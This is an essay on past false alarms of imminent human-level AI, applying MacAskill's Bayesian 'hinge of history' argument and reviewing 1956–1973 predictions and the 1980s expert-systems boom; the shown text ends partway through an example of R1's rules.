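# Past false alarms of imminent machine intelligence and how far they discredit today's evidence

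## Why evidence of imminent AI might mislead

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have more than once announced that machines as intelligent as people were close. The best-known announcements date from 1956 to 1973, and a second, more doubtful wave came in the 1980s with the boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. The machines did not arrive either time. Many researchers and companies now expect them within years, and the systems they point to can do far more than anything from those decades. The earlier episodes still matter because they are evidence of how often convincing signs of machine intelligence appear when it is not near. If that happens often, seeing such signs again should not change anyone's estimate much.

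Most past predictions are about human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Others are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The two could arrive at different times. Cheap, narrow systems might transform the economy before any machine reaches human level, or the first human-level machine might cost too much to run to change much for a while. So a failed prediction of human-level machine intelligence is only indirect evidence about transformative AI.

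The question of how much weight such signs deserve comes from a debate in ethics. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill asked whether people alive now have exceptional influence over the long-run future, and concluded that they probably do not. MacAskill co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A time is pivotal, as the term is used here, if a given amount of effort can do more for the long-run future then than at almost any other time. MacAskill uses the word "influential" instead, and his definition takes into account what people know as well as what they have the opportunity to do, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all later history but had no way of knowing it did not live at an influential time.

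The answer has practical consequences for anyone who wants to help future generations. MacAskill calculated in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (a 2020 working paper, published as a book chapter in 2022) that money invested at a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. Unless the present offers unusually good opportunities, altruists might do better to invest their money and let their successors spend it.

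There are two main reasons for thinking the present is pivotal. One is that the risk of human extinction may be unusually high now, because of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and may fall later. The other, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, is that the first AI well beyond human level could permanently set the values that govern civilisation. If such a system is coming soon, the people who can affect how it turns out live at a pivotal time. Much of the evidence that the present is pivotal is therefore evidence that very capable AI is close.

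### Bayes' rule in odds form

MacAskill's argument is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 5 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

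posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that for a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

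*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a test of this sort. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 18 of those test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick.

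The test finds nearly every sick patient, but most of the people it flags are well. When a test already catches almost all the true cases, the strength of a positive result depends almost entirely on how often the test flags healthy people. Making this test perfect at finding the sick would raise the ratio only from 3 to 3.3. Cutting the false positive rate from 30% to 3% would raise the ratio to 30 and the probability that a flagged patient is sick to 88%.

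### The false-positive argument

MacAskill starts from a very low prior that this century is the most influential. In the 2019 post he supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, roughly until the last stars form. That gives an expected million centuries to come, and if each is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a 1 in a million chance. Earlier centuries are plausibly more likely, so he also tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of that span, which gives 1 in 100,000. He called the argument very rough, and later corrected it to say that the prior should be 1 in *n* given that civilisation lasts *n* centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment under the post, and Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) both dispute priors this low.

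He then asks how far the available evidence could raise that figure. The steps are these:

1. Suppose the present really is the most influential time. People would then almost certainly have evidence that seems to show it, so the probability of the evidence is about 1.
2. Suppose it is not. People might have similar-seeming evidence anyway. If just one century in the past 10,000 years offered its inhabitants evidence of that strength, the probability is about one in a hundred, or 0.01.
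3. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.01, which is 100.
4. Prior odds of about 1 to 100,000, multiplied by 100, become odds of about 1 to 1,000.

Even after a hundredfold increase, the hypothesis remains very improbable. Better evidence of the same general kind would not change this. The probability in the first step cannot exceed 1, so with the second fixed at 0.01, the ratio cannot exceed 100.

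MacAskill considers one century in a hundred a conservative count, and his own examples support this. They are the times of Moses, the Buddha, Christ and Mohammed; the Reformation; the colonial period; the start of the industrial revolution; and the two world wars. At one century each, they fill about eight of the hundred. The probability in the second step would then be 0.08, the ratio about 12, and the posterior about 1 in 8,000.

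The count is loose, though. MacAskill claims that people in those centuries might have had good evidence of living at the most influential time "had they thought about it". He is judging what they could have concluded, from up to three thousand years later, rather than reporting what anyone did conclude. Some of the examples may also be true positives in a sense, since the founding of a world religion could well have been among the most influential times in history. MacAskill includes the period that produced the major religions in a separate list of candidates.

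MacAskill calls the claim that now is the most influential time "fishy" as well as improbable, and he explains the difference with a pack of cards. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but a random-looking order gives no reason for suspicion. An order running from two to ace through each suit is equally improbable, but it has an obvious rival explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. For the claim that we live at the most influential time, the rival explanation is that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

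He gives several reasons to take that rival seriously. Present events are easier to see than past or future ones. People who want more action on extinction risk, himself included, have a motive to find the risk high. People have also often overestimated the dangers of new technology, and he cites nuclear power, the bicycle and the train. He admits that these are anecdotes and says he would like someone to study how often people overreact and underreact. In the later chapter he adds the case of Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to subdue the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin went on to unify China, so Li Si's view was not foolish, but hardly anyone today would rank that moment above all others in 10,000 ages.

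MacAskill's final estimate in 2019 was somewhat higher than the 1 in 1,000 in his worked example. After considering other factors, such as how early in history people now live and how fast the economy is growing, he put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

### Yardsticks for the strength of evidence

MacAskill uses two benchmarks to show how much evidence the hypothesis would need. The first is a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance. This p-value means that if the treatment did nothing, a result at least as extreme would occur 5% of the time. He writes that such a trial has a likelihood ratio of around 3. The second benchmark is a likelihood ratio of 100, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys classed as decisive.

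The figure of 3 comes from *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), which puts the ratio for p = 0.05 between about 2.5 and 3.4 under reasonable assumptions. Benjamin and colleagues call this weak evidence and suspect that many scientists would guess it is stronger. They suggest that the prior odds of an effect being real in psychology may be only about 1 to 10, in which case a result at p = 0.05 still leaves odds of roughly 3 to 1 against the effect. At a stricter threshold of 0.005, the ratio rises to between about 14 and 26.

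Compared with these, the ratio required in the 2019 post is large, since raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a ratio of about 10,000. The 2022 chapter requires a much larger one, because MacAskill counts people instead of centuries and asks for the chance of being among the million most influential people who will ever live. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, that chance is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a ratio of about 10 million. He does not repeat the estimate of 0.01 in the chapter, relying instead on the comparison with trials and on the observation that the arguments for a pivotal present were informal, with little data or trend extrapolation behind them. He still concludes that the evidence is "almost certainly a false positive".

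A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, divided by its probability given the negation. In the medical example, the Bayes factor is 3 and the posterior odds are 0.75. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the figure of 10 million only makes sense under the correct definition. Under the footnote's definition, a posterior of 1 in 10 would give a "Bayes factor" of one ninth, whatever the prior.

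The comparison with trials can also mislead by making the required evidence seem greater than it is. MacAskill writes that the evidence would need about three million times the weight of a good trial, and Harris repeats the figure in *Summary*, a short account of the chapter for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Far fewer than three million trials would be enough, because likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Two trials with a ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 9, and three give 27. Nine such trials would meet the standard in the 2019 post, and fifteen would meet the one in the chapter. But independence is hard to achieve, and fifteen arguments that all rest on the same assumption about AI progress are worth little more than one.

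### A rate from AI's own history

The weakest number in the 2019 argument is the 0.01. MacAskill offered it as a plausible guess based on religions, wars and revolutions, and none of his examples involves AI. They show that people can easily feel they live at a turning point, but the case for expecting transformative AI rests on what machines can do and how fast they are improving. How often the birth of a religion seemed momentous is a poor guide to how often machines have seemed close to matching people.

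The history of AI is a closer reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a frequency. Using it also changes the hypothesis from "this is the most influential time in history" to "transformative AI is imminent". Testing the second hypothesis doesn't involve comparing the present with a million future centuries, so its prior need not be close to 1 in 100,000.

Counting cases requires a definition fixed in advance, or else any burst of enthusiasm could go into the tally or stay out of it to suit the conclusion. An alarm, then, is a period in which leading researchers, pointing to working systems, say that human-level machine intelligence may be about twenty years away or less. Each condition keeps something out:

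- Novelists and journalists predict thinking machines all the time, so the people speaking must be leading researchers.
- Speculation from theory alone is not the kind of evidence now in dispute, so they must have working systems to point to.
- A forecast for the next century does not suggest that anything is imminent, and nobody could check it for a long time.

An alarm is false if the predicted machine does not arrive in the period named. The false-alarm rate is the probability of seeing an alarm in a given period if transformative AI is not imminent, and the detection rate is the probability of seeing one if it is. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The narrower task is to replace MacAskill's 0.01 with a false-alarm rate taken from the record of past alarms.

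The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when human-level machine intelligence is not imminent. It is easily confused with the share of past alarms that proved false. Until human-level machine intelligence arrives, every alarm whose deadline has passed is false, so that share is bound to be 100%. It would be 100% whether researchers had raised one alarm in seventy years or one every year, but a new alarm would be rather informative in the first case and almost worthless in the second. The scientific literature adds to the confusion by using the term "false positive rate" in both senses. Benjamin and colleagues use it for the share of significant findings that are wrong, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for the chance that a healthy patient tests positive, which is the quantity required for Bayes' rule.

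The unit of time also has to change, because MacAskill counted centuries and AI research has not yet lasted one. Only years or decades would work, and with so few separate episodes any rate will be rough. The rate may also favour imminence much less than his guess does. If, purely for illustration, alarms had filled a quarter of the field's history, a new alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 4, about what a single trial at p = 0.05 provides.

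That would hold if we knew only that an alarm had been raised. "Leading researchers say it is close" is a coarse description of the evidence, like "the patient has a fever". Temperatures of 38 and 41 degrees are both fevers, but 41 may favour a serious illness far more strongly. MacAskill's argument is coarse in the same way, because he treats all seeming evidence of a pivotal time as one kind of event, whatever its strength. Someone who thinks the present evidence is much stronger than in past episodes can accept his arithmetic but reject his ceiling of 100.

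MacAskill has moved in that direction. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and that the evidence had put people in a "radically different position" from 2017. He cited models that do well on tests of machine-learning research, well-documented trends in computing power and algorithms, and a surge of investment that can happen only once. He also said that detailed reasoning about mechanisms had predicted the spread of the coronavirus, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI better than the assumption that broad trends would continue. But he had tracked those predictions informally, so his comparison may reflect the selective memory he warned about in 2019. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, do not share many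 of his present views. If he is right about the evidence, the rate of past alarms gives only a starting value for the likelihood ratio, which must then be adjusted for the differences between today's systems and the ones that earlier researchers pointed to.

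## The predictions of 1956 to 1973

AI got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Over the next seventeen years, several of the field's founders predicted machines that would match people within a few decades or less. Later writers often quote these predictions without their context. Muehlhauser (2016) examined many of the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

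### The demonstrations

The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw introduced in 1956, proved theorems in elementary logic. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, described how it worked in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Given a theorem, the program looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that implied it in a single step. If it found none, it listed other statements that would imply the theorem and tried to prove each of those. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. For one of them it found a more elegant proof than the book's, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that listed the program as a co-author.

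The problem was small, though. The system had five axioms and three rules of inference, and dealt only with how statements combine through words such as "and", "or" and "not". The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, using a systematic procedure instead of the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided the Logic Theorist's search. Minsky thought Wang had partly missed the point, because Newell, Simon and Shaw cared less about these theorems than about solving difficult problems in general. He conceded that the Logic Theorist was no "brilliant success" by human standards.

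The same team's General Problem Solver followed about two years later. Its method did not depend on the subject. It compared the current situation with the goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference and, if that operation was not yet possible, made it possible first. One of its successes was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The puzzle has at most 32 positions, defined by how many missionaries and cannibals are on each bank and where the boat is. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported that Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT had put the program's techniques to more practical use, predicting which shares an investment trust officer would buy and how many of each.

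Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions and picked the most promising move. It also learned, using one routine that stored past positions with their outcomes and another that improved how it scored new ones. By 1964 the program consistently beat Samuel, and it had won against a former Connecticut champion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that checkers suits this approach unusually well. Captures are compulsory and there are only two kinds of move, so a program can explore as far as twenty moves ahead.

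Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, took a different route with the perceptron, a learning machine loosely modelled on the brain. A grid of on-off sensors fed through random connections into a layer of "association units", which fed a few output units. Rewarding correct answers strengthened the connections behind them, so the machine could learn to tell squares from circles without anyone programming a definition of either. Rosenblatt described the general problem as recognising any member of a class from a limited sample, such as a man in any posture or costume. By 1964, however, experiments had shown only that the perceptron could get better at recognising letters and numerals. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who took the idea seriously, noted in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that nobody had yet properly reported the experimental results. He had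 also heard that Rosenblatt considered his own latest mathematical analysis incorrect.

The last of the famous demonstrations was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user could type an English instruction to move one block onto another, and the program would do so in a simulated world and answer questions about what it had done and why. That world consisted of a table, a box and a few coloured blocks and pyramids, and the program could discuss almost nothing else.

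### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The talk, which appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), gave no date for this. It did allow ten years for four narrower achievements:

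- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Besides the Logic Theorist, Simon cited working systems that distinguished the letter A from the letter O, played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed counterpoint. He called his assertions very strong and warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, sent the journal a sardonic reply. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes his advice that anyone hoping to be honoured as a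 prophet should never make negative predictions.

Burck reported in 1964, three years before the deadline, that Simon stood by the forecast. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after the deadline. By then, as Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) notes, computing power had doubled many times. In an email exchange the following year (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

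Simon's most quoted claim dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving some kinds of unstructured problem.

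This reason for doubt is weak, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. People can have it even in work that machines do better, provided that the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere. Simon himself wrote that machines would "technologically" be able to do everything, but that people would "economically" go on doing the jobs in which they were least outclassed. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes similar remarks by Simon from 1960 in the *Communications of the ACM* column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023). Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, and to duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within ten.

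Good went further than Simon and predicted machines well beyond human level. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a good enough machine could then design a better one, setting off an "explosion" after which machines would do all scientific work. In 1962 he put the explosion in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist by the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. This was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962, although the two dates were for slightly different events.

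Good's forecasts depended little on the demonstrations. He extrapolated from hardware and from what he knew of the brain. In the 1959 paper he explained that the case for intelligent machines rested more on the speed and reliability of electronics than on anything existing programs did.

Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In an article that year he played down existing programs, describing a few machines that proved undistinguished theorems or sometimes beat their designers at games. But he believed that intelligent machines would strongly influence, and "quite possibly" dominate, an era that was just beginning. *Fortune* printed only the stronger half of that sentence in 1964. It also reported Minsky's prediction that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty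 years. He thought a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, or might never come "if we loaf", the magazine reported. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Other hopes from the period are known only from later accounts. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Even cautious writers mentioned fairly short periods. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), argued that people and computers working together would produce the main intellectual advances for a long time. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance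 before 1980, but allowed that the wait might last centuries. Most early papers gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about the subject.

### The quotation in Life magazine

The most extreme prediction is probably not genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, and that its powers would be incalculable a few months after it reached genius level. Darrach added that other researchers thought this too hopeful and often said "give us 15 years".

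Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser could not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky again said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, also said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers at the time and had demonstrated nothing to him. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says that Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without instructions.

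It is harder to establish what Minsky did expect in 1970. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977, and the earliest of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. By then the disappointments of the early 1970s could have changed what both men thought, or what they remembered thinking. The *Life* quotation and the remark about fifteen years, which has the same source, are too unreliable to use as evidence. That leaves Minsky's published statement of 1967, which is itself optimistic.

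### Why the demonstrations misled

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the founders of artificial intelligence expected anyone who understood great chess playing to have understood the core of human intelligence. They reasoned that if a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought somebody should have paid attention to the brilliant players who were otherwise unexceptional and the brilliant people who played badly.

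Chess was a poor guide in two ways. First, progress at the game was slow. A program at Los Alamos beat a weak player in 1956 on a reduced, six-by-six board. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus found in 1965 that the only apparent improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. Second, the computer that eventually beat the world champion could do little besides play chess. Samuel had anticipated this in 1964, when he explained that his checkers program won by using perfect memory and sheer speed to make a detailed but unimaginative analysis, and that he expected the same of any championship chess program.

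A deeper difficulty was that the search grew exponentially with the length of the solution. If there are ten choices at each step, a solution of 20 steps is one of 10^20 possible sequences, and a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead. Minsky estimated that checkers has about 10^40 possible lines of play and chess about 10^120. He calculated that a computer made from every particle in the galaxy could not search all the lines in chess, so he did not expect better hardware alone to solve the problem.

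The founders knew all this, which is why they put so much effort into heuristics and planning. Suppose a program can find four intermediate goals that divide the 20 steps into five stages of four. Each stage has 10^4 possible sequences, so the whole search takes about 50,000 trials instead of 10^20. But for most problems, nobody knew how to make a program find the right intermediate goals. When researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity in the 1970s, the key tasks in planning, learning, reasoning and game playing usually turned out to be NP-complete or worse, meaning that no known method avoids explosive growth in every case.

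Success on small problems therefore gave little indication of how a method would do on large ones. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved simple theorems in 1959, and the following year he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines did not do so in that time. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised the same program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians credit the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

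Getting machines to learn proved difficult too. R. M. Friedberg tried to get a machine to write short programs by trial and error, reinforcing the individual instructions that appeared in successful attempts. Minsky reported that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Changing one instruction at a time rarely changed the result, so the machine got almost no guidance, and when a program worked, it had no good way to tell which instructions were responsible.

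### Setbacks and the disputed winter

Machine translation failed first. Programmers could easily build an automatic dictionary, and early progress persuaded many of them that they would soon have a working translator. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed the field, explained that they had solved many problems quickly because those were the simplest, and that the few left were very hard. Choosing the right meaning of a word, for example, requires some understanding of the context. By the mid-1960s, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. American funding dried up after an official committee found in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one.

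In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical results on what simple neural networks cannot do. They proved, for instance, that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece if each association unit receives input from only a limited part of the picture. The results did not apply to networks with more layers, which nobody yet knew how to train well. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say in their standard AI textbook that funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing.

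The Lighthill report of 1973 had a narrower purpose than its reputation suggests. According to Haigh, Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military agency that paid for most American AI research, from funding work without a direct military use.

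Many accounts call the following years the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest fell after expectations were disappointed. Haigh denies that there was one. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, likewise calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

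The two accounts are partly about different people. Membership figures show that interest was spreading through many universities, but Haigh allows that the few laboratories that had depended on large military grants, whose members wrote most of the memoirs, may have suffered. Growing membership did not mean that researchers were more confident about human-level machines. Muehlhauser's sources disagree about funding but agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was. Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" as a freshman in 1974, remembered that a few years later its methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

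### Whether the error was visible at the time

Dreyfus made the most detailed case against the optimists before their deadlines had passed. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess the work of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In most of these fields, he found dramatic early success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns, but in pattern recognition he didn't find even the early success.

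Dreyfus argued that these programs lacked abilities people use all the time. A chess player notices that a rook looks undefended and only then works out what to do about it, considering fewer than a hundred positions. Dreyfus thought this noticing depends on a vague awareness of the whole board, not on a rapid unconscious search. People also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity until the context resolves it. In his view, programs could do without these abilities in rote tasks, such as looking up words, and in small formal systems, such as elementary logic, but not in chess or ordinary language. Researchers assumed that all these activities lay on one continuous scale and counted every success as progress towards the far end, which Dreyfus compared to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards reaching the moon.

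Dreyfus's conclusion went beyond his evidence. He held that significant progress on the harder activities would need "computers of an entirely different sort", perhaps resembling the brain. But by the time of Wollowski's *Alchemy and AI* (2024), neural networks running on digital computers had overtaken people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition. In his angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert fairly accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none existed. Muehlhauser, more generously, takes Dreyfus to have meant digital computers running the hand-written symbolic programs of the day, and finds his critique largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Readers who believed Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right to dismiss the twenty-year forecasts, but if they had also accepted his argument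 about digital computers, they would have been badly unprepared for what came later.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, was cautious but did not call anything impossible. In 1961 he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "qualified success", and that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which many components shared each function. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

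The computer experts failed to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who was not an expert on computers himself. At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false". Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but said it was still possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Pierce answered that these were nice bets, and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see the result.

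Readers outside the laboratories could find such doubts too. In *Fortune*, Burck quoted John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge, two researchers who disagreed about almost everything else, comparing the field to pioneers on a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs. Burck also wrote that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice.

Muehlhauser asked himself whether he would have believed the optimistic predictions at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mainly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to make a forecast, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's report. He is not sure of this, because he read the report knowing how the next fifty years had gone, and at the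 time he might have ignored a philosopher whom the experts dismissed. Long-range forecasting was also more respected then, and the research showing how badly experts do at it was still decades away.

His uncertainty is reasonable, but anyone could have checked at least the chess prediction by comparing the programs of 1956 with those of 1965, which had hardly improved. A similar comparison for translation or theorem proving would have shown that good results on easy cases had not led to good results on hard ones.

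### The period as an alarm

Few of the famous statements meet all three conditions for an alarm: the speaker was a leading researcher, could point to working systems, and predicted machine intelligence within about twenty years.

| Statement | Time allowed | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | "Visible future" | No, because only the narrower predictions have a date |
| Good, 1959 and 1962 | About 20 and 16 years | Doubtful, because he relied little on working systems |
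| Simon, 1960 | 20 years or less | Yes |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime" | No, too vague |
| McCarthy, 1963 | 10 years | Probably, but known only from Moravec's later account |
| Minsky, 1964 | 30 years | No, too long |
| Good, 1965 and 1970 | Up to 35 years, then about 24 | No, mostly too long |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" | Borderline |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 | 3 to 8 years | Excluded, because he denied saying it |

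The period counts as a false alarm, mainly because of Simon. He was one of the most eminent people in the field and had helped to write the programs he cited. In 1960 he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but no such machine existed by 1980. McCarthy's reported goal and Minsky's 1967 statement make it less likely that Simon was alone, as does a 1972 survey in which about a quarter of computer scientists in or near the field expected adult human-level machines within twenty years. The alarm was still weaker than its reputation, because the optimists failed to convince many of their colleagues and the programs they cited visibly stopped improving on harder problems soon after the predictions.

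## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

The failures of the 1960s and early 1970s led many AI researchers to turn to expert systems during the 1970s. These programs start with what a specialist already knows about one task, so they avoid most of the exponential search that had caused more general programs to fail. Some saved companies a lot of money. Companies and governments spent billions of dollars on AI in the 1980s, but the boom was over by the end of the decade. It counts as a false alarm only if leading researchers took the success of expert systems as a sign that human-level machine intelligence was near.

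### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge is a collection of rules, each of which gives some conditions and the actions to take when they all hold. The program, called an inference engine, has a working memory that lists the facts of the current case. It finds the rules whose conditions match those facts, chooses one and "fires" it by carrying out its actions. This changes the facts, so different rules may match next, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

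The best-known expert system, R1, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, which customers chose from a list of several hundred. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, Polit explains that some orders contained incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones. Technical editors had to check each order by hand, which held up production. R1 took an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing the technicians where everything went.

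John McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives English versions of two of the program's rules. McDermott, who developed R1 at Carnegie Mellon University, had written hundreds of them. Slightly simplified, the two work like this:

1. The current task is to assign devices to controllers. The order includes a disk drive that can connect to two controllers, and two controllers of the right type are free.
2. These facts match the first rule, which assigns the drive to both controllers. The drive now has its controllers, so the rule cannot fire for it again.
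3. Later, the current task is to fit circuit boards into slots. The next board connects terminals to the computer. There are enough free slots for it, but it has no panel space yet.
4. These facts match the second rule, which changes the current task to checking for panel space. Rules for that task can now fire.

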